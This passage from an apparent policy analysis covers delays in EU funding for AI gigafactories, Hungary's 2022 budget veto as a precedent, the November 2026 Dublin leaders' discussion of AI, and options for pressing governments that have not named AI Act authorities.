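| EU money | €1 billion | €4 billion |
| Matching national money | €1 billion | €4 billion |

When the call opened, only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). This equals the EU's share of phase one, so phase two probably depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The Indian Express reports that a dispute among governments over competitiveness spending in that budget is holding up the gigafactories.

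Gigafactory applications were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had come in and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. It later moved to 4 February 2027, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December for the larger projects, so larger and smaller projects may have had different deadlines at some point.

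The organisers announced a further extension in late October, saying that Member States needed time to complete their national budget procedures and submit their funding commitments. This problem was foreseeable in July, because euro area governments present their draft budgets by mid-October and normally adopt them by the end of December. A deadline of 12 November therefore required many of them to promise money that their parliaments had not yet approved.

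The delay also affects the companies that want to build the centres. České Radiokomunikace, which leads the Czech bid, has signed agreements with a Spanish and a German firm that want to use tens of megawatts of the site's capacity. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the bid and was briefly the Czech government's AI envoy, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. If the evaluation takes as long as the Commission originally planned, the extension to February will delay construction by 12 weeks. The centres have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so some might not open until late 2028.

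### Hungary's veto in December 2022

The next long-term budget needs unanimity, and Hungary showed how one government can use its veto when it vetoed an €18 billion loan to Ukraine for 2023. A majority could approve the loan, but changing the budget rules so that the EU budget could guarantee it required unanimity. On 6 December 2022 Hungary refused, saying it opposed more joint borrowing and would rather help Ukraine directly.

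Hungary had other matters to settle with the EU. The Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion of Hungary's EU funds over concerns about corruption, and the country's plan for spending pandemic recovery money was awaiting approval. Hungary was also blocking a minimum tax on large companies.

The other 26 governments prepared to guarantee the loan themselves, which would have required separate national procedures. Hungary dropped both vetoes on 12 December. In the same set of decisions, governments approved Hungary's recovery plan and reduced the amount to be frozen to €6.3 billion.

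The delay lasted less than a week, so the veto did little direct damage to the loan, but it helped Hungary bargain over something else. A government could do the same with the 2028–2034 budget, for example by holding up AI funding until it gets more for its farmers.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

The heads of state and government discussed AI in depth for the first time at an informal European Council on 13 November 2026, four days after Politico's report on the missing authorities. *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, published by the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, lists the 27 leaders and von der Leyen as participants and António Costa, the president of the European Council, as chair. Costa wrote in his invitation that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first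 AI summit*).

Two outsiders briefed them. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, joined the discussion on competitiveness, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined the one on AI's effects on society. Mensch has argued that Europe should not give up on building the most advanced models. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, warned that AI could outgrow human control and puts the risk that it will eventually wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

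Industry and academia were both represented, but both speakers had backgrounds in AI development. Press accounts mention no representative of trade unions, sectoral regulators, NATO, the intelligence services or civil society in the room. Leaders can hear from their own regulators and intelligence services at home. A hospital regulator or a union could have described problems that AI is already causing, which a company founder and a scientist worried about extinction are unlikely to know in detail.

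The preparatory note covered a wider range of subjects than the invited guests represented. According to the Greek technology publication Infocom, it covered Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models, and how public-sector purchases could support European suppliers. It also covered job losses, discrimination, disinformation and attacks on essential services. The leaders could hardly have examined all of this in part of a day, especially after Ukraine became the second main topic.

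Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, describes limited enthusiasm for discussing AI. The Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were "much more important things", meaning choosing who would represent the EU in Ukraine peace talks. A European official said the discussion had alternated between AI's threat to humanity and its economic benefits. Another conceded that the leaders would not pretend to be AI experts.

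They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, Belgium. Von der Leyen said that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment for "tech sovereignty" and that the Commission would make a proposal on financing, according to The Brussels Times. Costa said that the next long-term budget would be decisive. None of the accounts mentions a commitment by the late governments to name their authorities or provide the gigafactory money by a set date.

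Unions and employers will take part in a Social Summit in 2027, where AI's effect on employment will be a main theme. If the summit takes place after February, leaders will discuss the subject twice before they hear from both groups together. By then the Commission may have presented its financing proposal, which would make it harder to add money for retraining.

### Three remedies and their limits

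Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open *infringement proceedings* against governments that have not met their duties under the AI Act. The Commission would first send a letter of formal notice, which normally gives a government two months to reply. It could then send a formal request to comply, called a reasoned opinion, and finally take the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

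Governments are used to such letters. The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action* reports that in one round in 2026 the Commission wrote to all 27 of them about late rules on the energy performance of buildings and to 23 about environmental crime. The threat is also weaker for the AI Act than for those laws. The treaties let the Court impose a fine in its first judgment when a government fails to report how it has written a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would normally have to win one case and then bring a second before the Court could fine a government. A letter takes little effort and gives a minister an argument for putting the subject on the cabinet's agenda, so proceedings against the six countries that had made no choice could still be worthwhile, even though they would not provide the new authority with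 staff.

A *coalition of willing states* could go ahead without the rest. This suits projects that need money more than common rules, and the gigafactory programme already works this way, with 18 Member States in the purchasing agreement and nine outside it. Yet even those 18 needed more time for their budgets. A coalition removes the veto of governments that don't want to take part, but each willing government still needs its own parliament's approval. Nor can a coalition replace the authorities that some countries have not yet named, because the AI Act applies in all 27. The countries left out may be the ones that most need help, since Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria have neither joined the agreement nor named an authority.

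Pakosta would prefer a single European overseer to 27 national ones, and says Estonia and the Finnish prime minister have been leading efforts on EU-level oversight. Central supervision would spare small countries competing for the same few engineers and give companies one interpretation of the law. But the AI Office has had trouble hiring for the work it already does. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that low pay, a slow hiring process and pressure to balance nationalities had left senior posts empty. A central body would also need people who speak the languages and know the hospitals, schools and employers of 27 countries. Governments would have to amend the Act to create it, and in the meantime some might use the plan as another reason not to appoint anyone.

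A coordinator with a narrower job would avoid some of these problems. The AI Office could keep a pool of technical experts for national authorities to borrow in difficult cases, while each authority stayed responsible for inspections and complaints. This would help Estonia more than a court case would, though Estonia would still need someone in Tallinn to receive the experts.

A coordinator in Brussels cannot approve national budgets, so the leaders need to press for the gigafactory money. If the current deadline holds, applications close on 4 February, the day before the leaders meet in Alden Biesen. Costa could open that meeting with a list showing which governments have and have not sent their funding commitments and named their AI Act authorities.
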